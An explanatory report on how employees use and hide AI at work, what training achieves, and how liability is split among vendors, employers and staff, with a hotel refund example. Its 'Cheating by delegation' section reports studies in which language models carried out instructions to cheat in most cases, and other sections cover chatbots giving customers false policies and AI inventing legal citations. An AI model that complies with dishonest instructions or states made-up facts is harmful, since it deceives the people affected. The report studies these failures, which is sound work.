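The broadest figures come from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey that included more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. It seems to be the latest edition, so the answers are about two years old. Of the employees who used AI at work, 48% had at some point put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool, and 34% had done so at least sometimes. 57% had hidden their AI use or presented AI-generated content as their own, and 56% had used AI tools without knowing whether their employer allowed it. The researchers suspect that people understated their bad habits, even though the survey was anonymous.

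Estimates of unapproved AI use vary widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten of 25,000 UK respondents had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. The same article cites a Microsoft figure of 71%. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, because it is harder to admit to using a tool your employer would dislike than one it didn't supply. The security firm Cyberhaven, which sells protection against such use, tracks data movements instead of relying on what employees admit. It found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts and that almost 40% of AI interactions involved sensitive data.

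The Melbourne survey also compared employees according to the policy they thought their employer had.

| Employer's policy on generative AI | Share of employees | AI users who admitted breaches such as uploading company data |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6% | 67% |
| Policy or guidance on use | 34% | 56% |
| Employee doesn't know | 19% | 38% |
| None | 41% | 33% |

The table can't show that bans are useless or harmful, because it counts breaches only among people who use AI. Under a ban, staff who obey drop out of the count, which leaves only people who have already ignored the rule. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. In the firm with a ban, 21 use AI anyway and 14 of them upload company data (67%). In the firm with no policy, 60 use AI and 20 of them upload company data (33%). The firm with the ban has a higher percentage, but fewer of its employees upload data. Firms with sensitive data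 are also more likely to write a policy, which could distort the comparison.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG conclude that bans may be ineffective and that having a policy does not guarantee compliance. More than half of AI users with guidance had still broken the rules, which supports the point about policies. In a survey reported by CMOtech UK, 22% of UK employees said they would carry on using AI tools despite a ban and possible disciplinary action, as did 28% of senior decision-makers. A ban might therefore stop most people, but it would work less well on senior decision-makers, who have to enforce it.

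### Why staff hide their use

Some people think being good at using AI includes hiding that they used it. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people who used generative AI for work at least once a week, including a lecturer, a trainee solicitor and an accountant. The skills they valued most were knowing what AI could do for them and removing the signs that they had used it. The lecturer checked his own writing against his university's guidelines for spotting AI in students' essays, and took out words such as "delves" and "underscores".

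Part of this is ordinary editing. Xia and colleagues distinguish critique, in which people correct an AI draft because it is bland or wrong, from concealment, in which they hide their use of AI because they fear being judged, though the same edit can do both. One interviewee, a social media manager, used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't mention it. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he liked the idea of her coming back to him with other problems.

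Others had defensive reasons. The trainee solicitor thought older colleagues would look down on AI. A cybersecurity engineer wouldn't admit to daily use while her company's policy was still in draft, though she assumed everyone else was doing the same. A software engineer said nobody cared how the work got done. Nineteen people recruited online can't show how common this is, but larger polls found similar secrecy and worries. HRreview's *UK workers 'hide AI use and fear its social implications'* reports that a third of more than 1,500 British workers did not tell bosses or senior colleagues that they used AI, and only 13% discussed it openly with senior staff. About a quarter thought co-workers would doubt their ability if they admitted it. In the Deloitte survey, 63% worried that their manager might think AI could do their job.

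These fears have some basis, since Xia and colleagues cite research in which people who disclosed AI use lost credibility and trust. Staff who are taught to be open about using AI are therefore being asked to take that risk for the benefit of whoever reads the work next. This is probably the main reason to doubt that a module on honesty will change much by itself.

Ordinary AI training can make it easier to hide AI use. Receptionists, for example, learn to rewrite drafts in their own words and add the sympathy themselves. This is good service, but it also removes the evidence that AI helped. It makes sense to teach editing and the handover note in the same exercise, so that staff practise improving a draft without hiding where it came from.

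Hidden use also conceals mistakes and stops colleagues learning from each other. The interviewees got many of their best ideas from other people's experiments, which they could hear about only if someone mentioned them.

### Hardly anyone has measured honesty

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained staff in the ethical use of AI and then checked whether they kept data out of public tools or admitted using AI. Experiments on AI training have measured how much people use AI, how good their work is and whether they catch errors. The Melbourne survey found that AI literacy was the strongest predictor of whether employees questioned AI output, while greater trust in AI predicted less questioning. But employees reported their own literacy and conduct, and those who overrated their skill would probably overrate their conduct too.

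*Making Workers AI Ready* (Giuntella and colleagues, 2026), a trial registered in April 2026, is the closest thing to a test of AI rules. The researchers planned to recruit about 3,000 US workers for a paid writing or coding task in which AI was optional. A random half would first read a statement that they were free to use AI or not, that workers remain responsible for the final output, and that their choice would not affect their pay. Separately, a random half would read about evidence that AI raises productivity. The task was scheduled for April and May 2026, the registration runs until May 2027, and there are no results yet.

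The statement is meant to remove the fear of being judged that the interviewees described. The trial measures whether people use AI, how well and how fast they work, and how they feel about the task, but not whether they are honest about using AI. The researchers ask beforehand about guilt and whether using AI feels like cheating, so the trial may show whether permission matters most to people with those worries. They could also have tested honesty by asking participants at the end whether they had used AI and checking the answers against a record of what each person did.

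An employer can make that comparison when staff use its approved tool. If the hotel's log shows 400 AI drafts passed on to another shift, and 100 of the handover notes mention AI, staff disclosed their AI use for a quarter of those drafts. The employer has no such record when staff use AI on their private phones, and they may lie if asked directly.

An old survey technique avoids this problem. Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" incriminates nobody. If 62% say yes to having used an unapproved chatbot, 50 points of that come from the coin and the other 12 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the real share is about 24%. The coin also makes the estimate less precise. If all 300 of the hotel company's staff took part, the margin of error would be 11 points either way, which is good enough to tell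 a widespread habit from a rare one but not to detect a small improvement after a course.

### What other workplace training has achieved

Without direct evidence, employers have to rely on studies of how people behave after training in other subjects. Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to get people to click a harmful link or reveal a password, is probably the best studied. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to five groups and, over eight months, sent each person roughly one fake phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. Clicking the link took people in four groups to a training page and people in the fifth to an error message with no training.

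The trained groups clicked on the fake emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The email's appeal made a much bigger difference. On a fake login warning, 3.4% of the untrained group clicked, compared with about 1.1% of the trained groups. On a fake change to the holiday policy, 31.0% of the untrained group clicked, and the trained groups ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%. The compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had just taken it clicked as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

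One reason is that few people read the training. More than half of visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter were completed. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Pasting a guest's email into a chatbot is like clicking a phishing link in some ways. Both take a few seconds in a busy shift, and nothing visible goes wrong afterwards. So the hospital results are a good reason not to rely on an annual data-protection course, or on a page that pops up after a mistake. They apply less well to deliberate breaches, because someone who uses a banned chatbot usually knows about the ban, whereas someone who clicks on a phishing email has been fooled. The employer can also supply a safe tool that does the same job, a remedy the hospital didn't have.

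Evidence about American investment advisers is more encouraging. Rules and ethics made up 80% of their qualifying exam, the Series 66, until a 2010 reform cut the share to 50% to make room for technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions of the exam and worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the older version were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

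The difference also appeared for fraud and theft, which everyone knows are wrong, so the exam seems to have affected what people thought acceptable and not just which rules they knew. The least experienced advisers responded most (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*). According to Walsh's MIT Sloan article on the research, *Can ethics be taught?*, the exam often had no effect on advisers who had a history of misconduct or worked in firms where it was common.

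The study was not randomised. The two groups qualified in different years, one of them mostly before or during the financial crisis, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they could see. Both versions of the exam tested ethics, so the study doesn't compare ethics teaching with none. The bigger obstacle to applying the result to AI training is that advisers had more at stake. They had to pass in order to sell advice, and anyone can look up their misconduct records online, whereas a receptionist who clicks through an AI module loses nothing by forgetting it. The result is still a reason to teach and test the rules in a new employee's first weeks, before they pick up their colleagues' habits.

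Many employers do much less and just ask staff to read a policy. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a very similar approach in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The code, from a professional association for computing, tells members, for example, to avoid harm and respect privacy. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical dilemmas from software work. Explicitly telling people to consider the code had no observable effect on what they said they would do.

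With 168 people, the test could have missed a small effect, and what people say about an imaginary dilemma is a weak guide to their conduct. But people usually give more virtuous answers to hypothetical questions than their conduct would justify, so a code that doesn't change even those answers is unlikely to change much about how busy staff behave. The finding applies well to an AI policy that staff read once and sign, but less well to one that a supervisor discusses with a team, using the team's own emails.

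It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a blog about research on programming, points out that in the same data, participants who knew a news story about a bad practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, and people who follow such news may be more scrupulous anyway. Still, the finding is a reason to open an AI course with a real incident, preferably one from the staff's own company.

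Online diversity training is the closest match in format to AI ethics training, as a short course about fairness that people take at their desks. *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with 3,016 employees of a global organisation. Some took a course on bias against women and others took a placebo course, and the researchers tracked their attitudes and decisions at work for up to 20 weeks. In groups that had been less supportive of women, the course changed attitudes but not behaviour. According to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, the hour-long course did change behaviour among employees who were already supportive, such as women in the United States.

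Staff surveyed after a course on AI ethics may say they care more about fairness or privacy without changing how they work. The parallel with training people to treat colleagues fairly is weaker for simple rules, because fairness takes judgement in many small situations, whereas "never paste a guest's email into your own phone" forbids a single act. Studies of AI training would also benefit from a placebo course, because people who know they are being studied often behave better whatever the course contains.

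### Cheating by delegation

People can be more dishonest when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. Others instructed a machine to report for them. When they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

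People who set a goal can ask for profit and leave the machine to work out how to get it, so they never have to ask for a lie. Other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, either for a person or for a language model. When the instructions called for outright cheating, people carried them out 25% to 40% of the time and the models 58% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating in the request restrained the models more than general appeals to ethics did, but usually didn't stop the cheating completely.

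The stakes were small, the participants were playing a game, and newer models may refuse more often. Nobody in these studies received training, so the results can't show that a course would help. But they do suggest that courses could cover how staff word their instructions to AI. A duty manager who would never tell a receptionist to invent a damage charge might tell an AI agent to "recover as much as possible from deposits". Most courses on responsible use warn people about false output and leaked data, and would not prompt the manager to reconsider that instruction.

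In one useful exercise, managers write an instruction for an agent that handles disputed deposits, then swap with a partner who lists every dishonest way to satisfy it. The writer adds limits, such as "charge only for damage that the housekeeper recorded before the guest left", until no dishonest way is left. A second person should read any instruction that lets an agent deal with money, because the agent may well accept a shady request that a colleague might object to. Managers need this training more than receptionists do because they set the goals.

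### What helps the rules hold

The usual advice is to combine a course with conditions that make honest behaviour easier. Most of this advice is sensible, but almost none of it has been tested in experiments involving AI.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Tested on honesty with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | In surveys, some users of unapproved tools blame limited access to approved ones | No |
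| A clear statement that AI use is allowed | Trial of about 3,000 workers, results not yet published | No, the trial measures use and performance |
| Written examples of what is allowed | Small hint from developers who knew news stories | No |
| Managers who disclose their own use | Interviews, and the weak effect of ethics exams in firms where misconduct is common | No |
| No penalty for reporting errors | Argument only | No |

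The strongest case is for giving staff approved tools. CMOtech UK reports that 24% of employees who used unapproved tools cited limited access to approved ones, and 21% said the unapproved ones were more efficient. Rules alone don't seem to remove the demand for unapproved tools. According to Deloitte Ireland's *Nearly two-thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* (2026), 90% of respondents reported a lack of policy or guidance in 2024 and only 19% had none in 2025. Yet 65% were still using free tools or paying for their own, though some of their employers may not have minded. For the hotel, an approved tool has to work on the shared tablet as well as the office computer, or housekeepers will keep translating on their phones.

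Another 21% used unapproved tools because they didn't want their employer to store or see their data. Managers who read individual logs to catch rule-breakers could push more staff to use unapproved tools on their phones.

Written examples should name the tool and the act. A receptionist told "Do not disclose confidential information" still has to decide whether a cancellation email is confidential. She has much less to decide if the rule is "Don't paste guests' emails into a chatbot on your phone; use the drafting tool, and delete the name and room number first". A good policy also lists what people may do, since more than half of the AI users in the Melbourne survey had used a tool without knowing whether they were allowed to. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Claims Journal, argues that organisations cannot block every AI tool and need to discuss openly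 the ones staff want, and set clear limits. This is expert advice, and nobody has compared firms that follow it with firms that don't.

When managers mention their own AI use, it is easier for staff to mention theirs. A junior data analyst interviewed in Xia and colleagues' study had assumed that his boss wrote reports unaided and was surprised to learn otherwise. A supervisor could begin a shift briefing by describing an AI draft that went wrong that week and how they found out. This only works if the story is true and the supervisor follows the same rules as staff.

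A promise not to punish people for reporting errors matters because a quick report can limit the harm. If the receptionist owns up to the refund email straight away, the hotel can write to the guest before they cancel; otherwise the guest finds out from a card statement. The promise should cover honest mistakes that people report promptly, including mistakes made with an unapproved tool, because otherwise the staff most likely to have leaked something have the best reason to keep quiet. It need not cover someone who keeps uploading guests' data after a warning.

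The hotel company could try the promise on some teams first and judge it using the planted errors from its email tests. When someone sends a draft with a planted error, the supervisor can point out the bad sentence at the next briefing without naming the sender, then count how many senders come forward by the end of the day. The numbers would be too small to prove anything, but if nobody comes forward in either group, staff don't believe the promise, and another hour of training won't persuade them.

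## How responsibility is shared between employers, vendors and staff

Suppose the receptionist admits the next morning to sending the refund email, which gave the guest a written promise that the hotel's terms don't support. Different parties may be responsible for preventing the mistake, paying for it and taking the blame. EU law divides the duty to prevent harm between the company that builds an AI system and the employer that uses it. The employer usually pays, but the person who sent the email tends to be blamed.

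### What the vendor builds and what the employer does with it

For high-risk systems, such as software that scores job applicants, the EU AI Act assigns most of the work to the provider. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current text. Before selling the system, the provider has to document it and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and afterwards it has to correct faults. It also gives the employer instructions explaining what the system is for and how to use it properly.

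The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Under Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to interpret and override its output and stop the system, according to Safeguards AI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*. For the hotel company's CV software, this might mean a screen that shows why an applicant scored 41 out of 100 and a button that moves the applicant up the list. Awareness is the weakest of these safeguards, since doctors who had spent 20 hours learning about AI's errors still followed wrong advice.

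The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, inform workers and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so CV software that marks women down for career breaks could cause one even if nobody is injured.

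Responsibility depends heavily on what the vendor has put in writing. According to the definitions that Eduverse reproduces, a system's intended purpose includes what the provider states in its sales and promotional material as well as in the instructions. A vendor whose brochure promises to "pick your best candidates automatically" will find it hard to argue later that the scores were only suggestions, so the employer has reason to file the brochure with the contract.

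The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems won't apply to recruitment software until December 2027, and they will probably never apply to a tool that drafts emails, which isn't high-risk. For that tool, the Act requires little beyond the general AI literacy duty and the rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI. The remaining responsibilities come from contracts and ordinary negligence law.

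### How an employer can become the provider

Under Article 25, an employer takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident.

Suppose the hotel company has licensed a general chatbot for writing emails, and a recruiter asks it to rank 40 CVs. The Act lists that use as high-risk. If it counts as modifying the chatbot's intended purpose, the hotel company has become a provider and needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment and a CE marking, which it could not realistically produce. A single request might not count, because the recruiter has changed nothing in the software. A written procedure telling all five recruiters to do it would be much harder to defend.

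The original vendor would normally have to help the employer, as the new provider, for example by disclosing the system's known limitations and failure modes. But the vendor has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Any sensible vendor will put this in its terms, so the employer would not get that help. The recruiters' course should therefore teach them never to use a general chatbot to rank, score or filter applicants.

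### Paying for what staff do

In most legal systems, an employer is liable for harm its employees cause in the course of their work. Common-law countries call this vicarious liability. The employer is usually liable even if it had forbidden the way the employee did the work. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus company had to pay after its driver blocked a rival's bus and overturned it, although the company's printed instructions prohibited this. Similarly, a receptionist who uses a banned chatbot to answer guests is doing the employer's work in a forbidden way.

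EU data protection law works similarly. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot avoid paying compensation just by showing that someone under its authority disobeyed instructions. If a hotel receptionist pasted details of a guest's illness into a private AI account, the hotel would need to show more than that its policy prohibited this.

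The guest could in principle sue the receptionist too, but the hotel is better able to pay. Whether the hotel can then recover the cost from the receptionist varies by country. German labour courts generally make employees pay nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and most or all of it only for gross negligence or intent.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on who pays when a company's AI misinforms a customer. It comes from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days, but linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights and applied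 in time, but Air Canada refused the claim.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including what its chatbot says. It found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

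The decision binds no other court. Days after it appeared, the legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed". Air Canada never filed the contract terms it relied on, so the case doesn't show what a well-drafted disclaimer would have achieved. Nobody sued the chatbot's supplier or any employee, so the case settled only that Air Canada had to pay the customer.

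The tribunal's method of calculating damages is useful for the hotel. The tribunal put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in if the chatbot had given the right information, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Suppose the hotel's guest loses the price of the first night, €140. On the tribunal's approach, the false rule cost the guest nothing if they were too ill to travel and would have cancelled anyway, but €140 if they had only a cold and would have come had they known about the fee. The guest might also argue that the email was itself an agreement to waive the fee, and courts in some countries might accept that. A legal dispute over €140 would not be worthwhile for the hotel.

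### When poor training becomes a legal claim

Customers seldom need to prove that staff were badly trained, because the employer is usually liable for their mistakes anyway. A separate claim for negligent training matters mainly when the employee acted so far outside the job that the employer isn't liable for the act, or when the claimant wants to show that the company itself was at fault.

Such a claimant generally has to show that better training would have prevented the harm. This is hard if training has only a modest benefit, even when the employer provided none. If untrained staff miss 30% of planted errors and trained staff miss 20%, as in the earlier example of planning a trial, training would have prevented ten of every 30 errors that untrained staff missed. The chance that training would have prevented any one of those errors is therefore one in three, well below the "more likely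 than not" standard that civil courts usually apply.

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer is liable for harassment by its staff unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it, and training can be one of those steps. In *Allay v Gehlen* (2021), a company lost even though it had trained its staff. Colleagues' behaviour had shown that the training had gone stale, and the appeal tribunal agreed that a reasonable employer would have refreshed it. An employer accused of discriminating through AI could likewise be asked what its course taught, how long ago staff took it, and whether managers noticed that it hadn't worked.

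### Defective software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Recital 13, which DataGuidance's *EU* summarises, treats developers of software and AI systems as manufacturers. Covington (2025) adds that claimants can now recover for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount.

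The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Vendors update AI tools frequently, so a guest injured in 2028 by a tool the hotel bought in 2025 may have to argue about which update made it a new product.

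If the hotel's translation app dropped "sesame" from a kitchen notice and a guest ended up in hospital, the guest could claim against the app's developer without proving carelessness. The kitchen's failure to check the notice would not reduce the developer's liability, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less on account of someone else's mistake. Companies also cannot exclude this liability by contract, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

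The vendor might still argue that a wrong translation is bad information, not a defective product. The recitals of the EU's new product liability directive exclude information as such, and the Court of Justice decided a similar point under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for hours when it meant minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A guest harmed by a wrong translation could answer that a newspaper, as a physical product, only has to print the words correctly, whereas translation software is meant to get the meaning right. No court appears to have settled which view applies to AI output.

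The refund email falls outside the directive, which compensates people, not companies, for injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover money lost because of a false promise, or discrimination by itself. The European Commission had proposed a second directive on AI liability but shelved it, which according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) leaves this one as consumers' main route to compensation for harm from AI. To recover a lost room rate, they have to rely on contract law.

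The United States and the United Kingdom have no general statute that divides duties between AI vendors and employers. American courts apply ordinary negligence, contract and discrimination law, and states and cities add their own rules. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City can fine users of automated hiring tools up to $1,500 per violation per day. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers software sold on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

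### What vendors promise in their contracts

Employers mostly have to rely on their contract with the vendor. Contracts for business versions of AI tools differ in detail but tend to follow a pattern.

| Subject | Usual term | What it means for the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data | The vendor won't train its models on it by default | The approved tool is safer than a free account |
| Copyright | The vendor defends the customer if someone claims the output copies their work, with exceptions | Useful for advertisements, irrelevant to refunds |
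| Accuracy | No promise, and the customer must check output before relying on it | An invented rule is the hotel's problem |
| Compensation | Capped, often at about a year's fees, with lost profits excluded | At €20 a month for each of 115 users, €27,600 at most |

The accuracy term matters most for training. The vendor uses it to make the hotel responsible for checking, and the hotel's AI policy passes that duty to the receptionist, who cannot pass it to anyone else.

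Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* advises employers to review vendors' warranties and promises to cover claims, and their own right to audit the system. A large bank can negotiate these terms, but a hotel company with 300 staff will probably get the standard contract. It would do better to ask for things that cost the vendor little, such as notice before the model changes, exportable logs, and a setting that shows the relevant paragraph of the booking terms beside each draft.

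### A vendor in court over hiring

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, tests whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. The first plaintiff, Mobley, alleges that companies using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the tools disadvantage older, disabled and Black applicants. Workday denies this.

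The court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because employers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants may bring age claims of this kind (HR Dive, 2026). In June she also let claims under California law go ahead, reasoning that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

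More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. In the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, the company asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse class actions that could cover millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that each customer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

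Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants in each group, but Workday says the data in the case doesn't include age.

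So far, the case establishes that a vendor can be sued as the employer's agent, but no court has found that the software discriminated. The ruling doesn't protect employers. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of joint liability, later claims against employers, and disputes over whether the vendor or the employer must cover the other's losses. Individual recruiters are not defendants, though a recruiter's record of overruling scores could become important evidence for their employer.

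### Lawyers and their invented cases

Courts have been much quicker to hold individuals responsible when they are lawyers. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which someone relied on material that AI had made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It listed 1,398 cases in May 2026. Vaquill AI (2026) found 2,184 by 10 October. American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). More lawyers use AI now and more judges look for fabrications, so the rise is weak evidence that lawyers are getting more careless.

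In *Landberg v. City of New York*, the most relevant case for employers, a lawyer's appeal brief cited three cases that didn't exist. In June 2026 the court fined the lawyer $8,000 and the law firm $2,500, although the firm's policy required lawyers to check AI research themselves and the lawyer admitted breaking it. The judges also criticised the opposing lawyers for not alerting the court to the fabrications (Flanagan, 2026, *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance*).

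Honesty made a large difference in other cases. A federal appeals court suspended two Californian lawyers for six months in June 2026, noting that they had blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI was involved. They eventually admitted that their brief writers had probably used AI in breach of the firm's policy. ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* quotes the court's statement that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if they had disclosed this and apologised at the start. In *Landberg*, too, the lawyer first told the judges that the cases came from a legal database, a book or another brief.

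The New York firm, by contrast, told the court that any future breach would bring "immediate disciplinary action" (Loudon's *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (2026)). That may reassure judges, but it also gives lawyers who find a fabricated citation a reason to keep quiet. In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up "clear procedures" at her firm (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026)).

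These rulings establish that a lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it, and that a firm can be punished even when its policy was sound. They are harder to apply to a hotel receptionist with a queue of guests, who has none of a lawyer's protection or power. Lawyers owe a personal duty to the court, can lose their licence, and can usually refuse to file a brief they haven't checked. The *Landberg* judges also stressed that they were dealing with a trained lawyer who had proper research tools.

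### Who should carry the blame

Employers argue that trained staff must check what they send. The employee sees the guest's email, knows the hotel and is the last person who can stop a mistake, and would have little reason to check without being responsible for the result. The New York and Californian rulings support this argument where people had the means to check. The argument is less convincing from employers that expect staff to teach themselves about AI. Christine Vigna, Dejero's head of personnel, disagrees with those employers, saying in Human Resources Director's *Should employers teach AI skills to workers who'll eventually leave?* (2026) that all employers have "a real responsibility" to train.

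Unions and other critics reply that training can shift blame onto people who lack the time or authority to prevent the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". In Elish's version, the nearest human takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the control-room operators although a misleading indicator light had hidden an open valve from them.

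A crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, as the earlier example of 60 drafts a day shows. Suppose the hotel's policy tells reception to check every draft, which takes two hours, but the rota leaves half an hour, enough to check 15. Even if the receptionist picks the riskiest 15 and catches every error in them, about three serious errors a week will go out. Management could work this out in advance, yet each bad email will carry a receptionist's name, and the signed training record will show that the receptionist knew the rule.

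The employers' best answer is that this is an argument against the rota, and that a policy can be fair if it matches the time staff have. That seems right. A hotel that tells reception to check only drafts about refunds, safety and contracts, and gives them half an hour to do it, can reasonably hold someone responsible for ignoring a refund draft, but not for wrong airport directions in a draft it told them to skip.

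Vendors' claim that they can't control how customers use their tools is largely true of a free chatbot on a receptionist's phone, whose maker knows nothing about the hotel, but less true of a tool sold for answering guests. The vendor of such a tool decides whether sending takes one click, whether the booking terms appear beside the draft, and whether to praise teams on the dashboard for sending drafts unedited. For high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a busy person accepting a fluent draft is easy to foresee. The vendors' best reply is that the hotel chose not to connect its booking terms, and where that happened, the hotel should be responsible for that choice.

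Worker consultation is the most practical way to settle these arguments before something goes wrong. The AI Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives, and only about high-risk systems. National law can go further. In Germany, an elected works council has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor staff and over how the employer carries out training, and it can bring in an outside expert to assess AI at the employer's expense. Unions can also bargain over new technology where the law gives them fewer rights, as they did in the Las Vegas casino contracts.

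A useful agreement would set how many drafts a person has to check in an hour, who may refuse to use a tool and on what grounds, and what happens to someone who reports their own mistake. It should also make the hotel's promise not to use planted errors for discipline binding, and extend it to the logs. Employers may object that such terms are too rigid for a tool that changes every few months. A clause that reopens the talks whenever the tool changes substantially would address most of that objection.

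### The refund email, party by party

In the original example, the receptionist used a free chatbot on a phone, and the email promised a refund that the hotel's terms didn't allow.

| | Duty | Evidence to keep | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the free chatbot | Make clear that it is an AI and warn that it can be wrong | Its terms and the warnings it showed | None, as it has no contract with the hotel and never dealt with the guest |
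| Hotel | Support staff's AI literacy, protect guests' data, give guests accurate information | The email, the booking terms, the AI policy, training records, that evening's rota | Pays or waives the €140, apologises, and assesses a possible data breach |
| Receptionist | Follow the policy, check rules and amounts, report the mistake | When and to whom they reported it, and any earlier request for an approved tool or more time | A conversation and some practice, or discipline if they hid the error or carried on after a warning |

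The data breach may turn out to be more serious than the refund. The guest's illness is health information, and EU law normally gives the hotel 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The receptionist should send a copy of the conversation to the person in charge of data protection and then delete it from the phone, rather than keep it as protection.

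If the draft had come from the hotel's own tool, the vendor's responsibility would depend on whether the tool had the booking terms. If it had them and still produced a 24-hour rule that wasn't in them, the tool would have failed at its job and the hotel would have grounds to complain, though the contract would probably rule out compensation. If the hotel had never given it the terms, the mistake would have begun with whoever set it up. The hotel should keep a record of which documents the tool could read when it wrote the draft, because the vendor will ask.

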